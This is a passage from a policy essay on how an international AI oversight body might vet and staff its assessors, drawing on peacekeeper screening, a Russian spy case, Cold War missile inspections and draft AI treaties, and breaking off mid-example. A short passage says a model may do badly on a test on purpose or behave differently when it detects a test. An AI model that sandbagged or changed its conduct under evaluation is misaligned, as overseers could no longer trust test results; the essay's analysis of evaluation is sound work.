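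The commission's standing was also in doubt. According to Just Security, the UN's human rights chief reported that the commission no longer had the credibility and independence to do the screening. It lost its top international accreditation in 2022 and regained it in May 2024. In June 2024 it decided to stop screening, saying that the work was outside its legal mandate and took experienced staff away from other duties. It also cited official pressure and uncertain funding. By the end of 2024 the UN was paying for only two consultants, down from eight.

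It is not clear what has replaced the procedure. In August 2026, as Sri Lanka prepared to send up to 900 people to a UN-authorised force in Haiti, the Haiti Support Group (2026) complained that the screening relied mainly on information from the Sri Lankan authorities. The UN had said vetting was under way but had not explained how it worked. The American embassy had already rejected at least one candidate, so here too another state may have known something the screeners did not.

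### Known people and hidden loyalties

The commission knew who its applicants were, and the war had left court cases, inquiries and thousands of witnesses. Public sources are good for connecting a known person with a known event, as the commission had to do, but much worse for revealing a secret loyalty.

Searches of public sources can even strengthen a false identity. Bellingcat, a group that investigates through such sources, easily found Cherkasov's alias, Ferreira, in a graduation programme and on social media. His real identity was harder to find, although it appeared in some leaked databases (*The Brazilian Candidate*, 2022). The FBI also found a 2008 photograph tagged with his real name on a Russian social network, by tracing a number in his phone, which Brazilian police had seized. Face-recognition software might have found the photograph without the phone, but only if somebody had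 thought to look.

His story contained contradictions of the kind the Sri Lankan commission looked for. In an application essay, he told his American university he had lost both parents in early childhood. But in his cover story he met his father again in 2010, and Brazilian records listed the supposed father's death in 2019. A careful interviewer with both versions might have caught him, but the university had no reason to send his essay to the court.

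His work history was suspect too. A former travel agency owner wrote a reference saying that "Ferreira" had worked for him, and had also sent him money on instructions from someone at a Russian consulate. If Cherkasov gave the court the same referee, the man would have confirmed the lie by telephone. A search into the referee's career might have revealed that he later worked at the consulate.

A spy who uses his own name would be even harder to find. Cherkasov needed a false nationality because a Russian would have attracted suspicion at the court. An AI body with rival states as members would employ their nationals openly, so an intelligence service could recruit a researcher with a real doctorate, who would have to hide only the recruitment.

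### What a body can check for itself

An AI body could still do a good deal without a government's help, as the following table sets out.

| Subject | What the body can do alone | What it must ask states |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Examine passports, compare dates across documents, search for the person's face online | Whether the birth record is true |
| **Degrees** | Ask the university | Usually nothing |
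| **Publications** | Read them, question the applicant about them, talk to co-authors | Usually nothing |
| **Past employers** | Call them, and check who owned and ran the firm | Tax and social security records |
| **Funding** | Ask who paid for the person's studies and research | Bank and tax records |
| **Declared interests** | Compare a signed list of investments, outside work and close relatives with public registers | Hidden accounts and foreign contacts |
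| **Criminal record** | Ask the applicant for a certificate | The record behind it |
| **Conduct at work** | Log who opens and copies files, and listen to colleagues' concerns | Surveillance, telephone records and arrest |
| **Work for an intelligence service** | Very little | Anything their own services know |

Even INTERPOL, which exists to help police forces share information, asks its recruits to supply their own criminal record certificates.

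The checks on expertise are the most reliable. A career is hard to fake in a small research field, because someone who claims to have spent four years testing AI models should have co-authors, code and former colleagues who remember them. An afternoon of technical questions would expose most impostors. These checks are useful for hiring because they establish competence, but they don't rule out that a competent person is a spy.

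A candidate's funding deserves more attention than employers usually give it. Cherkasov paid his American university more than $119,500 and made about 117 cash deposits totalling more than $89,000 at an American bank. The court could not see those deposits, but it could have asked how a supposed orphan without a scholarship had paid for the degree. An AI body could ask the same question of anyone with an expensive education or a privately funded research post, and request documents that a third party would have to forge.

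Observing staff on the job is the only check that continues after hiring. An AI body could start new assessors on harmless test cases and give them dangerous logs only after a year or two. This would limit the damage from careless or impatient people. It would do less against Russian intelligence, which supported Cherkasov's false identity for more than a decade and left another officer in Brazil for six years before he had begun any real spying.

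The body would depend on governments for everything in the table's last column, and some of them might lie to keep out a rival's best assessor. It could check some claims itself, for example by calling the university if a government said that a candidate had invented her doctorate. But if the government said that she had met a foreign case officer in Vienna, the body would have to believe it, ignore it or find another government willing to share what it knew.

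## The United States and the Soviet Union: accepting inspectors who openly serve a rival

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent its own citizens to count and measure the other's missiles. These inspectors openly worked for a foreign government, so neither host had to find out whether they secretly did. The two countries agreed to the same arrangement in the START treaty of 1991, as did the United States and Russia in New START in 2010. No neutral body took part. Each host protected its secrets by controlling what the inspectors could see.

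### Lists of names

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each government gave the other lists of its proposed inspectors, and the other had 20 days to reply. The treaty's inspection protocol, which the American research group FAS has republished, required inspectors to be citizens of the country that sent them. It did not require a clearance, and each government decided for itself whom it trusted. Many of the first American inspectors were military officers, and some had been attachés in the Soviet Union, so they presumably already held clearances.

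The later treaties kept the lists and changed some details. FAS's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* contains the START rules, and IPFM's *New START ABA*, the US government's article-by-article analysis, explains the New START rules.

| | INF | START | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Names each side could list** | 200 visiting inspectors and 200 resident ones | 400 visiting inspectors and 300 resident monitors | 300 visiting inspectors |
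| **Deadline for the host** | 20 days to reply | 20 days to reply | 30 days to issue visas |
| **Grounds for excluding a visitor** | A crime on the host's territory, a sentence or expulsion by the host, or a breach of the inspection rules | An indictment on the host's territory, a conviction or expulsion by the host, or a breach of the inspection rules | The same as START |
| **Grounds for excluding a resident** | Any | Any | No resident monitors |

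A START list gave each person's name, date and place of birth, and passport number if available. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tells states more about its inspectors, including their qualifications. But under START, the host needed only enough to search its own intelligence files.

Under START, the United States and the Soviet Union had less freedom to refuse each other's inspectors than states have to refuse IAEA inspectors. Moscow could reject an American it had previously expelled for spying, but not one it only suspected of spying. If Iran's agreement with the IAEA had contained this rule, Iran could not have removed a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors in 2023 in protest at European and American policy.

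Under the INF Treaty, each side could refuse the other's resident monitors for any reason, probably because someone who lives beside a missile factory for months has far more time to recruit its workers than a visiting inspector does. These refusals did little harm because each side could list 200 monitors but have only 30 in residence at a time. An AI body with 40 qualified people could not replace refused staff so easily.

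Inspectors had much the same immunity as diplomats. The host could not prosecute them or read their papers, and only their own government could waive the immunity. If the host decided that an inspector had broken the rules, the other side had to strike the person off the list and bring them home at once, without a trial and even if it disagreed with the complaint.

The secrecy rules were also realistic in letting inspectors report everything to their own government, which was the reason for sending them. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors needed that government's permission to disclose what they had learned. Under New START, the government also needed the host's consent before it let them disclose anything publicly. UNSCOM, the UN's first weapons inspectorate in Iraq, tried to stop borrowed experts from reporting to their own governments but could not enforce the ban.

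### Controlling what inspectors could see

Escorts from the host country could accompany inspectors everywhere and decided where the inspectors could go outside the inspection. Before a team left the airport, the escorts examined its equipment and could impound anything the inspection did not require. Equipment that stayed in the country was locked in a store that needed both sides' keys to open.

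Inspectors could not take photographs themselves. If they wanted one, an escort took it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. Inspectors could telephone their embassy, but only on the host's lines. Under New START, they could speak to a base's staff only through the escorts.

The most effective limit on INF inspectors was probably size. They could look inside a building or container only if it was big enough to hold a missile, missile stage or other equipment the treaty covered. A host could hide a new guidance system in a small box that the inspectors had no right to open.

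Both governments assumed the other would use inspections to gather intelligence. In January 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Agency to Check Treaty Compliance* reported that American inspectors would collect military and industrial intelligence, and that American escorts would watch for Soviet spying. The head of the FBI chose the new inspection agency's deputy director for counterintelligence, according to the agency's official history, republished by FAS.

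Later in 1988, ten Soviet inspectors visited a General Dynamics factory in San Diego that had once made launchers for cruise missiles. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the inspectors would be ten of the KGB's best agents and that the FBI would be watching them (*Increase in Espionage Feared*). The official gave no evidence that they were agents, but the precautions would have been the same if they had all been missile engineers.

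The Soviet Union also accepted people it had good reason to distrust. The first head of the American inspection agency, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, had led a small team of intelligence officers who observed Soviet forces in East Germany. A Soviet soldier shot and killed one of the officers in 1985. Lajoie said his agency's approach to security was to protect "what's not in the treaty" (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*).

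This protection was expensive. According to early American estimates, inspecting and escorting would require up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. In 1990 the Pentagon added a programme to help defence sites prepare for inspections, whose members included the CIA and FBI (*Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program* (1996)).

### Votkinsk and Magna

The treaty let each country keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one factory for as long as 13 years. The Americans chose the plant that had assembled the banned SS-20 missile in Votkinsk, a closed city about 600 miles east of Moscow. The Soviets chose a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II until June 1987. FAS's *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* notes that the Magna plant was the only American defence plant where Soviet inspectors ever worked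 continuously.

Hercules was still making other rocket motors at Magna. Before the inspectors arrived, the company began building a two-mile double fence, nine feet high, around 185 acres of the site. Every vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, or its longest stage, had to leave by a single road, according to the official history on FAS. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered or left each week. The Soviet inspectors watched the traffic, patrolled the fence and checked cargo above an agreed size, 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. They could do this without knowing what Hercules was making.

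Nineteen Americans arrived at Votkinsk on 2 July 1988 to join a small advance party. FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes how they worked in pairs around the clock, patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter and measured vehicles in front of Soviet escorts. Each side kept an original of every monthly report.

The American inspectors had a harder job than the Soviet inspectors because Votkinsk also made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. Someone might have hidden an SS-20 inside an SS-25's slightly larger container. The Americans therefore brought an X-ray system, CargoScan, to measure the missile's second stage through the wall of a railway wagon.

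CargoScan caused the most serious dispute at either plant, over what the machine could detect rather than who operated it. The Soviet Union presumably feared the images would reveal more about its newest missile than the length and diameter of one stage. In March 1990 the two sides agreed on technical changes that met Soviet concerns and still let the Americans take the measurements they were entitled to (FAS).

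The Americans sent contractors as well as officials. One company, Hughes Technical Services, supplied up to 23 of the 30 people at Votkinsk. A government sending AI inspectors abroad would probably also hire some from private companies, and the host might worry about commercial as well as state espionage.

Inspectors who lived beside a rival's factory for months also posed a risk to the country that sent them. The Soviet Defence Ministry hired young women who had just graduated in languages to work with the mostly male Americans. At least half a dozen marriages followed, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Nothing in the article suggests that any of these marriages involved espionage, but a security officer would have had to check whether they did.

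National clearance suited this risk well, because an American whom the KGB recruited at Votkinsk would mainly have endangered American secrets. The US government had the records and the motive to investigate, and the Soviet Union did not have to rely on the result.

### Why openness helped

One of the first Americans at Votkinsk was Scott Ritter, the marine who later accused the CIA of infiltrating UNSCOM's teams. The spying reports damaged UNSCOM because it had promised to be independent. At Votkinsk, nobody could have exposed Ritter as an agent of the American government, because that government had already sent Moscow a list with his name on it.

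Each side could also retaliate. American officials decided how to treat the Soviets at Magna partly by considering how they wanted the Soviets to treat Americans at Votkinsk. A state that inspects Iran through the IAEA has no such arrangement, because Iran does not send inspectors in return.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the verification of INF, START or New START. The few known attempts at serious cheating were all detected, though satellites and other intelligence deserve much of the credit. Baker also noted that the on-site inspections mostly involved simple measurement.

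But this system never produced a neutral ruling. Under the INF Treaty, an inspection report had to be factual, the host could add its own comments, and each government then drew its own conclusions. If American and Chinese experts inspected each other's AI companies in this way, Brazil or India would have to trust those experts' accounts of what they had found.

The system also depended on both governments wanting it to continue. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

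### Ninety-nine ways of checking

Two states that make an arms control agreement normally inspect each other. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) studied 99 verification mechanisms in Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements, the states inspected each other directly.

Agreements between more states were more varied, but most mechanisms still relied on direct inspection by rivals or neighbours. The parties used their own inspectors in 53 per cent of the mechanisms, a body that the treaty created in 26 per cent, and an existing outside body in 21 per cent.

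The study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. A second Uppsala article, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, uses the same 99 mechanisms but gives their source as 33 treaties, whereas Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements. Neither article explains the difference, but their percentages agree.

A bigger problem is that the figures count treaty provisions, not inspections carried out or cheating detected. One treaty can also contain several mechanisms, so the figure of 58 out of 61 may owe a lot to how Washington and Moscow usually wrote treaties.

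A state can demand a challenge inspection when it suspects cheating. International bodies conducted nine of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, although they accounted for only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues took this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters in hostile cases. But the reason may simply be that challenge inspections are more common in treaties with many members, which use international bodies more often anyway.

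The number of lists to review would alone make direct inspection awkward for a large group. If ten states all inspected one another, each would have to review lists from nine others, making 90 sets in all. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate.

### Warhead parts and the yes-or-no answer

The American and Soviet inspectors could do their jobs without seeing much that was secret. This was not possible when the United States and Russia later considered letting the IAEA check plutonium from their dismantled warheads, because some of the plutonium was still stored as warhead parts, whose shape, mass and composition were secret.

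The two countries and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative (JAEA, 2016). They wanted a method that would let a state submit even intact warhead components for inspection (Shea, 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*). The IAEA insisted on reaching "credible and independent conclusions". But the Non-Proliferation Treaty also required both countries to keep the agency from learning how their warheads worked.

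The treaty restricts who may have the information, however trustworthy they are, so better vetting could not have solved this. The agency also could not have done what it later did in Libya, where inspectors from nuclear-weapon states read the warhead documents. An American inspector who examined a Russian component would have learned a Russian secret, and a Russian inspector would have been checking his own country.

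The three parties therefore designed an instrument that would examine the component without revealing the details. One detector would measure gamma rays, whose energies show which forms of plutonium are present and in what proportions. Another would count neutrons that arrive in bursts, which indicate how much of one of those forms the component contains. Combining the two readings gives the total mass of plutonium.

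A computer would compare the results with agreed limits to determine whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons grade, and whether there was more than a set amount. Inspectors would see only whether the object had passed. An "information barrier", a set of hardware and software controls, would stop the measurements themselves from leaving the machine.

This moved the problem of trust from the inspector to the machine. The host had to be sure that the machine was not secretly recording its warhead design, in the way that American technicians allegedly used UNSCOM's cameras to record Iraqi radio traffic. The agency had to be sure that the host had not rigged the machine to approve an object that wasn't what the host claimed. Letting each side examine the machine helps, but whichever side handles it last could have altered it.

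Scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but by then the initiative had ended, largely because politics had changed in both countries. An April 2026 workshop, described in VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), was still considering how to verify warheads without exposing classified information. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a way to exchange warhead data while keeping it secret.

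Even a perfect instrument would leave some doubt about whether a warhead is real. Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that inspectors may be able to spot a fake with fairly high certainty, but that proving a warhead is real might require opening it, which no state would allow. They conclude that verification has to tolerate some uncertainty.

### Which AI evidence a machine could check

Some AI evidence could be inspected much as missiles were at factory gates. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre or read its electricity meter without learning how to build a better model. Rival states could let each other's officials do this under escort, and it would hardly matter who those officials worked for.

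Assessors could check other evidence with something like the Trilateral Initiative's instrument. A company could load its model onto a sealed computer, which would run an agreed set of simulated attacks and report only how many succeeded. For GPT-6.2 Astra on the British government's Zero Energy network, it would have reported 12 out of 12. The assessors would not see the attack method or the model's weights.

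They would also need to know that the company had supplied the right model. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from a file, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file. Matching fingerprints would show that the tested model was the one on the company's servers, as long as somebody had checked the servers.

Accepting a rival's inspectors would work best for a rule with a clear limit. Baker gives the example of an agreement to stop training a model once it reaches a set score on a test of cyberattack skills. But choosing the limit is harder than it was for missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present. They also expect AI capabilities to change every six to 24 months, so states would often have to renegotiate the test.

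Zero Energy shows what a sealed computer could miss. The computer would have reported 12 successes without mentioning the misconfigured router. The assessors could have corrected the network and repeated the test at little expense, which might have settled the dispute without anyone reading the attack log. But an expert would first have had to find the mistake, and the log is an obvious place to look.

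A failed test is even harder to interpret. The model may be unable to carry out the attack, the testers may have given it poor tools or instructions, or the model may have done badly on purpose. Unlike a missile, whose length stays the same when an inspector measures it, a model may behave differently if it detects a test. An expert would probably have to read the record of what the model did to tell these explanations apart.

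The log of a failed run is usually less dangerous than the log of a successful one, because it does not contain a complete working attack. An AI body could let more of its staff read logs of failed runs and restrict logs of successful runs to a small group. It would still have to be careful, since a model that fails at the last step may already have produced something new and useful.

Intelligence reports are the least suitable evidence for a machine to assess. If an informant told a government that a criminal group was using a model to attack hospitals, a sealed computer could not work out whether the informant was lying. The assessors would need to know who the informant was, or at least how that person had learned about the attacks, and governments rarely share that even with their allies.

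## AI bodies and treaty drafts: what they say about staff, and a worked example

No international body yet employs people to read attack logs or to question an informant's account of a state's AI programme. The UN's closest equivalent is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel summarises existing research, so its members do not need to see anything secret.

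The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the Commission to evaluate a company's general-purpose model and demand access to it, including the source code. The Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for this work, hires and borrows staff under the Commission's general rules. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, including members of a scientific panel of up to 60 people. Panel members must be independent of AI companies, publish a declaration of interests and take no instructions from anyone. These rules should exclude an expert who works for the company under review, but they would do little to expose one who secretly works for an intelligence service.

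Governments staff the most dangerous tests with people they have vetted themselves. Britain's AISI, which tests models with their safeguards off, puts its recruits through government vetting. According to its job advertisements, recruits must pass a basic security check, AISI strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorism check, and some posts need higher clearances. American companies give AISI access to their models on these terms, which is presumably easier because Britain and the United States already share so much intelligence.

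### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but the United States and China have not announced any plan to let each other's experts examine evidence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) give much the same account of the deal, except that the Americans prefer to call AI "super intelligence".

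In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). China's public summary did not mention testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident, or what should happen after an alert.

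The channel could work without either government trusting the other's staff, because each needs only its own cleared officials to send and receive messages. Trust would become a problem if Beijing warned that an American model had attacked a Chinese hospital and Washington asked for proof. According to EconoTimes, Brookings Institution fellow Kyle Chan said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. That would postpone deciding who may see the sensitive information.

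### The auditors promised to the White House

The White House accord of September 2026 covers outside assessors, but they will work for the companies they assess. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary, and the audits themselves have no deadline.

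Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore hire the firm that helped design its safety controls to judge whether those controls work. The criticism is fair, although Desai runs a business that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules.

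Security vetting is just as unsettled. The White House published five commitments with dates, covering safety teams, auditors, a plan for technical controls, minimum standards and board reviews. None covers the auditors' backgrounds, so each company will presumably apply its own security rules. The government could easily add a clearance requirement later, since the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the dates. That might reassure the US government, but an auditor hired by an American company and cleared by American intelligence would have little credibility with the Chinese government.

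### A draft treaty with an agency but no staff rules

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is one of the most detailed proposals for an international AI agency. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The draft would ban states from building superintelligent AI and create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to enforce the ban. The drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and they offer the text as an illustration.

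The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a size that leading companies passed years ago. A state would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance, hand over all the training code and give ISIA staff supervised access to the data. ISIA would log who looked at the data and prevent copying.

The draft is much vaguer about who these staff would be. A 15-member Executive Council, with permanent seats for the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, would appoint the Director-General by a two-thirds vote. The article that creates the agency has no rules on hiring, background investigations or secondment, and no equivalent of the UN Charter's short ban on taking instructions from governments. ISIA must maintain "robust security practices", but the draft does not define them.

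Where the draft does cover the choice of staff, it gives governments considerable power. *Article X* lets ISIA inspect a suspected site if a majority of the Council agrees, and the host must give access within 24 hours. But both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the ISIA officials on the team. The agency is to keep lists of approved inspectors so nobody has to negotiate over names during those 24 hours.

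This goes beyond the International Atomic Energy Agency's system, in which only the inspected state can refuse an inspector. The extra veto might make the accusing state more likely to believe a finding that cleared its rival. But the article sets no deadline for approvals and no limit on refusals, so a state that expected to lose a vote in the Council could block the inspection the majority had authorised by approving nobody to carry it out.

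Each member state would also send a representative to ISIA's Research Controls division, which would decide what AI research to ban. The draft does not specify whether these representatives would answer to the Director-General or to their governments, though the word "representative" suggests the latter. Article IX requires national agencies to share reports of accidental discoveries in restricted research with the same division. A new way to train a powerful model cheaply might be one of the most dangerous secrets ISIA held, and it would go to the division with the closest ties to governments. ISIA could restrict these reports to a few permanent officials, but the draft does not require it to.

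The testing rules assume more independent staff. Under *Article XIII*, ISIA officials would test models at the agency's own sites or at data centres it monitors. Governments might learn which tests the officials ran and receive a summary of the results, but they could not use another state's model without its owner's consent. That protection depends on the officials not telling their governments what they saw. The drafters cite the secrecy duty in the IAEA's Statute as a precedent, but the OPCW's experience suggests that such a duty is hard to enforce.

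The draft has more detailed plans for watching AI researchers than for checking ISIA's staff. The agency could interview people who used to do restricted research, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Former AI researchers would also be among the agency's most obvious recruits. The notes to *Article IX* cite David Luan, who then ran an Amazon research lab, as estimating that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model. Judging a model is probably easier than building one, so more people could work as assessors. But if ISIA wanted 30 people of the calibre Luan had in mind, it would have to hire more than a fifth of them.

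### Proposals from Oxford and Uppsala

Another approach is to reduce what assessors need to see. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. It concludes that states could verify rules about computing in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes would install special hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to run calculations on secret data without revealing it.

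The report describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, because the openness that proves a state is complying can also expose its weaknesses. The tradeoff is severe when a verification method reveals sensitive facts unrelated to the treaty. It disappears if the method proves compliance and reveals nothing else, which was the aim of the Trilateral Initiative's instrument for checking warhead parts.

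Harack and colleagues also explain why some findings require far more evidence than others. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is much harder. It can also show inspectors what a declared team is doing, but it will struggle to prove that it has no secret team. An accused state trying to clear its name may therefore have to show assessors material that has little to do with the accusation, which will make it care more about who the assessors are.

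Some useful work requires no secrets. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. One of the most practical is a public database of company announcements, research papers, patents and chip shipments. An independent research group could build it without anyone's permission, and the group's staff would not need clearances. Lists of all the hardware in each data centre would be harder to obtain, because companies would want to submit them confidentially to a central body with the power to demand them, and no such body exists.

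Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University proposed an organisation that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors if something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, because states are often reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would also make it harder for a government to dismiss an inspection as a rival's plot. The government could still accuse the inspectors themselves of serving a rival, and the proposal leaves open how to staff the organisation professionally.

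### The pay gap

Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify the main difficulty in hiring, which is pay. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. International salaries are usually free of national income tax, which narrows the gap, but a large gap remains. Someone who gave up a $500,000 job for the top inspector's salary would lose about $2.6 million before tax over the seven years that the OPCW allows staff to serve.

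Governments could afford these salaries. Thirty assessors on $1 million each would cost $30 million a year, about a quarter of what the United States once expected to spend on inspections and escorts under the INF Treaty. It would be harder to persuade member states to let a technical specialist earn several times as much as the head of the organisation. A body that kept to normal international salaries could still attract people who cared about the work, wanted a change or were already wealthy, but it could not count on finding enough of them.

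Secondment from governments avoids some of this problem, because people at national AI institutes have already accepted public salaries and can be lent without another pay cut. But the institutes have few of them, and governments would probably want their best people back, as they did with UNSCOM's inspectors.

AI companies could lend experts too, and could afford to keep paying them. They would have the most current skills and the worst conflicts of interest. An engineer on loan from OpenAI could help OpenAI by finding that a Google model was dangerous, or harm her own career by finding that an OpenAI model was. She might also own OpenAI shares. The body borrowing her could make her sell them, but she would still depend on the company for her salary and the job she hoped to return to.

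A large pay gap also gives companies and foreign governments a legal way to reward a helpful assessor. Instead of bribing her, a company could offer her a $2 million job the next year. A background investigation would not find the offer, because it might not be made until after the ruling. The body could bar her for a year or two from working for any company she had assessed, but it would probably have to keep paying her during that time, or good candidates would refuse the post.

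### ITAR 126.18: clearance or screening

American export law already lets employers choose between a national clearance and their own checks. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control who may receive American military technology. Section 126.18 covers foreign companies, governments and international organisations that may lawfully hold unclassified American technology but employ people of other nationalities. For example, a Swedish aircraft company with American engine data might employ an Indian engineer.

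The company must guard against the engineer passing the data to a country that the United States restricts, such as China, Russia or Iran. It can rely on a Swedish government security clearance, or it can screen the engineer itself for what the rule calls "substantive contacts" with restricted countries and have the engineer sign a secrecy agreement. Nationality alone does not disqualify anyone. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* lists the main warning signs as regular travel to restricted countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk.

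In this example, the engineer's clearance comes from Sweden, where the company is, and India has no role. An AI body could in the same way ask its host country to clear all its staff, so that a Swiss authority, for example, would check both American and Chinese staff. Neither the US nor China could then use a clearance to place an agent or punish an honest assessor. But Switzerland would know little about a researcher who had spent her life in Shanghai, and China would be unlikely to open its files to Swiss investigators.

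The screening option suits an employer because it is based on facts. An AI body could ask an assessor where she travels, who pays her and which foreign officials she meets, and compare her answers with her documents, without having to judge her loyalty to her country. But the screening would depend heavily on her honesty, and the United States accepts such screening only for unclassified technology. An international body that relied on it could not expect to receive American intelligence reports.

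The rule also works because one government decides which contacts are dangerous. China's list would be different and would have the United States near the top. If assessors had to satisfy both governments, the body would lose many of the people who knew most about the two countries' AI industries. Just Security cites a survey of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, which found that 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China. Of the AI researchers educated in China, 72 per cent now work at American institutions. The American government might worry about such a researcher's relatives in China, and the Chinese government about her American employer.

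Ordinary American export controls could keep foreign assessors from seeing evidence even before the question of clearance arose. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreigner in its office, the law treats this as an export to the foreigner's country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. An AI treaty would need an exemption from such rules. Otherwise, one letter from the Commerce Department could stop most of the treaty body's assessors from working on an American case.

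Just Security recommends matching the check to the harm a person could do. Most employees of an AI company would need only an immigration status check and a check against official lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, would also answer questions about foreign contacts. The few who could copy a model's weights or turn off its safeguards would face something close to a government clearance, followed by monitoring. An AI body could grade its posts in the same way, so it wouldn't have to investigate a lawyer as thoroughly as someone with access to weights.

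Even a company with a large budget faces limits on vetting that a state does not. Under a California law, job applicants can ask for a copy of some background reports that an employer buys, so a spy might learn what investigators had found. Just Security suggests that the federal government could keep sensitive counterintelligence information and give companies only a recommendation. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed American defence and intelligence agencies to build partnerships with AI companies and listed help with vetting as one possible form of support. A company that received only a recommendation would be in much the same position as Trygve Lie in 1949, when the State Department objected to UN staff without showing him the evidence.

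### What a clearance certifies

A national clearance certifies that a person is unlikely to sell secrets or give in to blackmail, and that she is loyal to the state that issued it. A rival state would welcome the first assurance but has good reason to fear that loyalty. If an assessor asks to read an American attack log, China's certification that she is loyal to China will not reassure the United States.

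A more thorough investigation does not reassure the rival, because a more reliable finding of loyalty makes the rival more confident that the assessor would help her government if it asked. The clearance also cannot show that her government will not ask. A state could promise not to influence its assessors, as UN members promise for UN staff under the Charter, but the rival distrusts the government making the promise.

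The strongest reply is that only her own government can investigate her properly, as the war crimes court's experience with Cherkasov suggests. If the AI body ignored everything her government knew, it would probably miss debts and criminal connections that threaten every member. The United States and China would both suffer if an assessor sold an attack tool to a ransomware gang, so each has a reason to investigate its own nationals honestly for that kind of risk.

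This reply justifies using a state's information but not giving the state the final decision. The body could ask for specific facts, such as convictions, unexplained income and contacts with third countries' intelligence services, without asking about her loyalty, and then decide for itself whether to employ her. The government might still lie or leave something out, particularly about its own agents. A rival should therefore assume that even a well-documented assessor may report to her government, and decide what to show her accordingly.

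### An invented dispute between two rivals

Suppose State A reports a training run of 8 × 10²³ operations, below the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. State B, its main rival, accuses A of using a second, undeclared data centre for another 5 × 10²³ operations, which would bring the total to 1.3 × 10²⁴. The AI body agrees with B, and A disputes the finding. A holds the training logs and its data-centre records. B has satellite images and a report from an informant inside A's company.

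The body has 30 assessors: eight from A, eight from B and 14 from other countries. Each rival objects to the other's eight nationals and to a different four of the 14.

If any objection removes a person from the case altogether, the two rivals remove 24 people between them and leave six. The treaty could instead let a state's objection bar a person only from that state's own evidence, which would give this result:

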